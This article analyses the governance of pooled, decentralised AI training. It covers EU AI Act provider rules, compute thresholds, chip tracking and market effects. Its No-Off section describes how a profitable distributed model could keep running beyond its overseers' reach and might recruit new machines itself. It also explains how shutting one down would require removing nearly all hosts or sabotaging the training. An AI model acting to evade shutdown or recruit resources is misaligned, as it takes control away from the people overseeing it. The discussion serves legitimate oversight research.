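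Epoch AI tracked the run from the outside while it was under way, months before the paper came out. But its estimate of the run's speed seems to have been more than ten times too high, so noticing a run is much easier than measuring it. The ledger doesn't record FLOP, and it lists addresses instead of names.

For rented computing, by contrast, Akash's ledger puts an upper limit on the computation in each lease but does not show whether the customer is training a model. To see both the purpose and the amount, overseers would need information from the customer or the machine. The cryptographic proofs and protected hardware now in development could certify some of that information for a regulator, or hide it from everyone.

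### Who answers for a pooled model in the EU

Some pooled models are already large enough to count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. The threshold for systemic risk is 1e25 FLOP, but the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose if its training used more than 1e23 FLOP. Covenant-72B used nearly five times that amount and Consilience nearly three times. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B used less than 1e23 FLOP.

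The duties at this level are modest. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the provider of a free, open-source model must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, but is exempt from some of the paperwork. ("Provider" is the Act's term for whoever is responsible for a model, not for someone renting out a GPU.) A provider that charges for access loses the exemption.

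According to the Taylor Wessing guide to these obligations, the Act treats a person, company, public agency or "other body" as the provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether or not anyone pays. A customer who rents GPUs on Akash and publishes the resulting model is therefore the provider, and the owners of the GPUs and the website that hosts the download are not.

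For a model with many contributors, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* identify either the coordinator or the consortium itself as the provider, depending on the facts and the contracts. This is hard to apply to a permissionless network, because its participants may never have signed anything or learned each other's names.

The provider of Covenant-72B is still easy to identify. It looks like Covenant AI, which chose the text, directed the training and released the model. Teutonic-I's provider is harder to identify. The subnet's developers set the rules of the contest and picked the final winner, but one miner trained that winner, and about 190 earlier winners had worked on the versions before it. The developers seem the best candidates because they had the model made and published it.

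Anonymous developers could write the contest's software, token holders could vote to start the contest, and an unknown account could post the result. The term "other body" might cover the token holders as a group, but regulators would still need someone to pay a fine. This is the clearest gap in the law, though it would arise only if a network operated without the identifiable people that every large run so far has had.

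The rules on modified models also leave a gap. Someone who changes an existing model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third of the original's training compute. In a contest like Teutonic's, each miner adds a little to the previous winner's work, so probably no single miner exceeds that threshold, however much they add together. The same rule limits what the Act can do about pooled reinforcement learning. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so an open network could improve such a model substantially without becoming responsible for it as a provider.

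A provider has to estimate its training compute to within 30% and record its assumptions, which even a willing one might find hard. Covenant AI could probably do it, since the two published estimates of how much text it trained on differ by only about a tenth. Teutonic's developers might struggle, because they have no record of what the miners did. The guidelines leave out failed experiments, which suggests that the losing challengers in a contest like Teutonic's would not count, though that exclusion may not have been meant for a contest with 1,960 losers.

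Above 1e25 FLOP, the open-source exemption no longer protects a provider from the main duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing that it will, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's notification rule is based on the assumption that developers can foresee crossing the threshold because they allocate computing power in advance. An open run depends on whatever computing power participants contribute, although its coordinator normally has a target in mind. Keeping the model secure is a bigger problem, because little can be protected when every participant downloads the whole model each time it joins.

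Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, order a provider to withdraw a model and impose fines. It cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, but it can act against businesses that use them. When a company builds a pooled model into a product for the European market, the model's original developer normally counts as the provider. If that developer has explicitly excluded Europe, the company that built the product becomes responsible instead. A business that sells an anonymous model may therefore be held responsible for it, even though individuals can still obtain the model freely.

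It is similarly unclear under SB 53 who has trained a pooled model. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so a company like Covenant AI would be exempt from them even after a frontier-scale training run.

### The No-Off Problem

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, has both defended pooled training and described its worst case. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) starts from a network in which people contribute computing power and receive a share of the model in return. The model stays split among their machines, and nobody can copy the whole of it. Users pay the owners for access.

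In a conventional company, a few people can order a data centre to turn off a dangerous model. In Long's network, the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. If the model is profitable, the machines' owners have a reason to keep it running, and others have a reason to replace any who leave. A sufficiently persuasive model might recruit new machines itself. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

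He writes that stopping the model would require all participants to withdraw within a short time. That is a little too strong. Suppose a network splits a model into seven groups of layers, as Pluralis-8B's did, and ten machines hold each group. The model stops when any one group has lost all its machines, if nobody has a saved copy of those layers. Someone who knew which machines held which layers would need to disconnect only ten of the 70. If machines went offline at random, though, the chance of losing a complete group would be:

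1 − (1 − q^10)^7

where q is the chance that any one machine goes offline. With half the machines gone, this is less than 1%. With 90% gone, it is about 95%. An overseer who cannot find particular machines would have to remove nearly all of them.

Long sees one way for a government to stop a training run in an emergency. If the network checks work only occasionally and relies on deposits to discourage cheating, the government could join the run and spend money on submitting harmful updates until the training failed. Research on better checks has the uncomfortable side effect of removing this option, because the methods that keep out saboteurs would also keep out the government. Perfect checks would leave only physical measures, such as cutting communications.

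The pooled runs to date have not had this problem during training. Pluralis could have stopped Pluralis-8B by turning off its own machines, on which the run depended. Covenant AI could have stopped directing Covenant-72B, which would have left participants with a partly trained model and no agreed next step. Kryś and colleagues take the future danger seriously because several projects are trying to remove these central roles.

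Once released, Covenant-72B cannot be shut down either, because anyone can download it. Ordinary companies have often created the same situation by publishing their models. Kryś and colleagues argue that publication is less serious than it sounds, because running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised chips in large data centres, where a government can intervene. Their argument holds for very large models and heavy use, but it is weaker for a 72-billion-parameter model, which fits in the memory of two H200s at 16 bits per parameter.

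### Why Long thinks openness lowers risk

Long nevertheless concludes that pooled training would reduce the overall danger from advanced AI, partly because it would make power less concentrated. He imagines most schools using AI tutors built on a handful of companies' models, which would shape how children everywhere think about contested questions. With shared ownership, smaller countries and their citizens could have a say in how such models work without paying to build their own.

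Long also expects less racing, arguing that if the combined computing power of many contributors exceeds that of any one company, companies gain more by joining than by competing. The networks have not reached that scale. Long bases his hopes partly on Bitcoin, which used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, around 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw. But AI hardware costs far more per watt than mining machines. At the cost per gigawatt of Anthropic's New Carlisle site, 17 gigawatts would cost around $545 billion, compared with about $30 billion for Bitcoin's equipment. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies would stay ahead because they can adopt any useful method that open networks invent.

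The evidence for Long's argument from transparency is mixed. He says that in a pooled run everyone would know the training data and methods, so a hidden flaw would be easier to find than in a company's secret model. Covenant AI did publish a good deal about how it trained its model, but Teutonic's miners used whatever text they liked and had to submit only the result. Opening a run to participants can make the model less transparent. It also lets in people who might plant a flaw, and the scoring systems in use would probably miss a narrow one.

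Finally, Long argues that a model nobody can copy is safer than one anybody can download, because nobody can remove the safeguards from a copy of their own. Any change would need the agreement of the model's owners. No large network has yet put such a model into service. Keeping the model inside the network protects it from misuse by outsiders, but it also means that overseers can turn it off only by persuading the network's participants or disabling the network.

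Some benefits do not depend on reaching the frontier. Kryś and colleagues mention training on private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, that owners would not hand to an AI company. The large open runs did not test this, because they used text rather than private records. To judge risk, Kryś and colleagues recommend comparing pooled models with what is already available. By that standard, the networks have added little risk so far, because better models are free to download.

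### Do thresholds still pick out the right models?

Ball's objection to compute thresholds does not depend on the success of open networks. He argues that as computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, better methods soon allow models below the new threshold to match those above it. He says models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months of its release. He sees splitting a training run among sites as a further strain on thresholds, but thinks training on millions of home computers is unlikely.

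Events have supported the first part of this. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models came from a closely watched company that didn't use scattered hardware. So a threshold can fail to cover a powerful model even when no one is trying to avoid it.

The laws partly make up for the limits of a fixed compute threshold. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer from then on. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 1047 would have added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so the compute needed to qualify would have risen as prices fell. But these measures work better for known companies than for an open network, because a regulator first has to learn that a model below the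 threshold deserves attention.

Ball would prefer governments to spend less effort on controlling AI development and more on the institutions they will need to live with it. He fears that strict controls would resemble the war on drugs and push developers out of sight. Kryś and colleagues also want more work on society's resilience, but they would keep export controls and improve the detection of split training runs. They and Ball disagree partly about how long thresholds need to last. Ball thinks thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the models that the largest few companies will train over the next couple of years.

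Epoch AI argues more narrowly that enforcement that relies on finding large data centres cannot bind models small enough for open networks to train. The largest documented open run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A ban on all training above 10^23 FLOP would already be difficult to enforce through data centres alone, whereas a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is still about 200 times the compute of that run. If open runs grow, the smallest model that such a rule can reliably cover will grow too.

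The researchers Transformer interviewed see no emergency yet. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the training over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power from them, and by sharing information they could detect a customer who splits a job among several providers. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, considers frontier training on ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

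Heim and Pilz mostly discuss companies that link their own data centres, so the marketplaces neither confirm nor refute their claims. Erdil's remark applies to open networks, but newer evidence has weakened it. When the article came out, its example of training with infrequent updates was a model with 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since used about eight times as much compute, and Epoch AI no longer expects slow connections to be the main limit. Erdil's conclusion still looks right, but now because the networks can't gather enough chips.

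The article's reservation concerns reinforcement learning, which needs less communication. If reinforcement learning becomes the largest part of making a frontier model, much of the work could move to scattered machines. INTELLECT-2 showed that outsiders can do this work. But someone still has to supply the pre-trained model, and Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next model. The shift has therefore been slower on open networks than Transformer's sources might have feared.

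### A developer's own scattered hardware

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that scattered private hardware could strain rules that depend on large, visible clusters. Its proposed remedies include tracking chips, protecting and encouraging whistleblowers, and examining accounts.

Tracking would start with the sale of a chip and follow it to later owners. The timing tests that can place a GPU near its claimed data centre could help if the owner cooperates. Whistleblowers matter because a large training run needs skilled staff, who know what they are working on even when an inspector does not. A company's accounts can reveal spending on chips, buildings and electricity that its declared business does not explain. Rahman also recommends cluster thresholds that consider memory as well as computing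 power.

These measures would do less for a pooled run, because anyone can already see its participants' addresses and no single set of accounts covers them all. Chip tracking would help with pooled runs too, since it could connect a server in the network to a buyer. The weakness of the marketplaces is no reassurance about private hardware, because an owner with enough money can get chips without offering a token.

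### Did the restrictions of June 2026 send customers to open networks?

Supporters of open networks have their own version of Ball's warning, which is that every restriction on a large AI company sends customers to networks that no government can close. Events in June 2026 seemed to support this, when a US order cut off access to Anthropic's models and the token prices of decentralised AI networks rose.

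A token's price shows what traders expect, and the usage figures for these networks don't clearly show that customers followed. DefiLlama's count of Bittensor's fees for 30 days in June averages about $16,000 a day, while Gaspar's estimate for May is about $47,000 a day. The two sources count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show whether usage rose or fell.

Akash's revenue began growing before the order. Its daily average more than doubled between February and May, and Overclock expected June revenue to be only about 5% above its late-May level. Even if Akash met that forecast, the earlier trend and the general GPU shortage would be enough to explain the increase.

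To show that the order caused a shift, someone would need weekly figures for text tokens served or GPU-hours rented on each network, before and after the order, and the same figures for ordinary companies that run open models. A business that loses access to Claude can switch to OpenAI or Google the same day, or to an open model on a conventional cloud, and has no particular need for a blockchain.

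Such a business wants a finished model, so more demand for inference would not by itself produce more training, and could make training harder by raising the price of GPUs. The rise in token prices might do more for training, since it makes miners' rewards worth more even without new customers, but the effect lasts only while token prices stay high.
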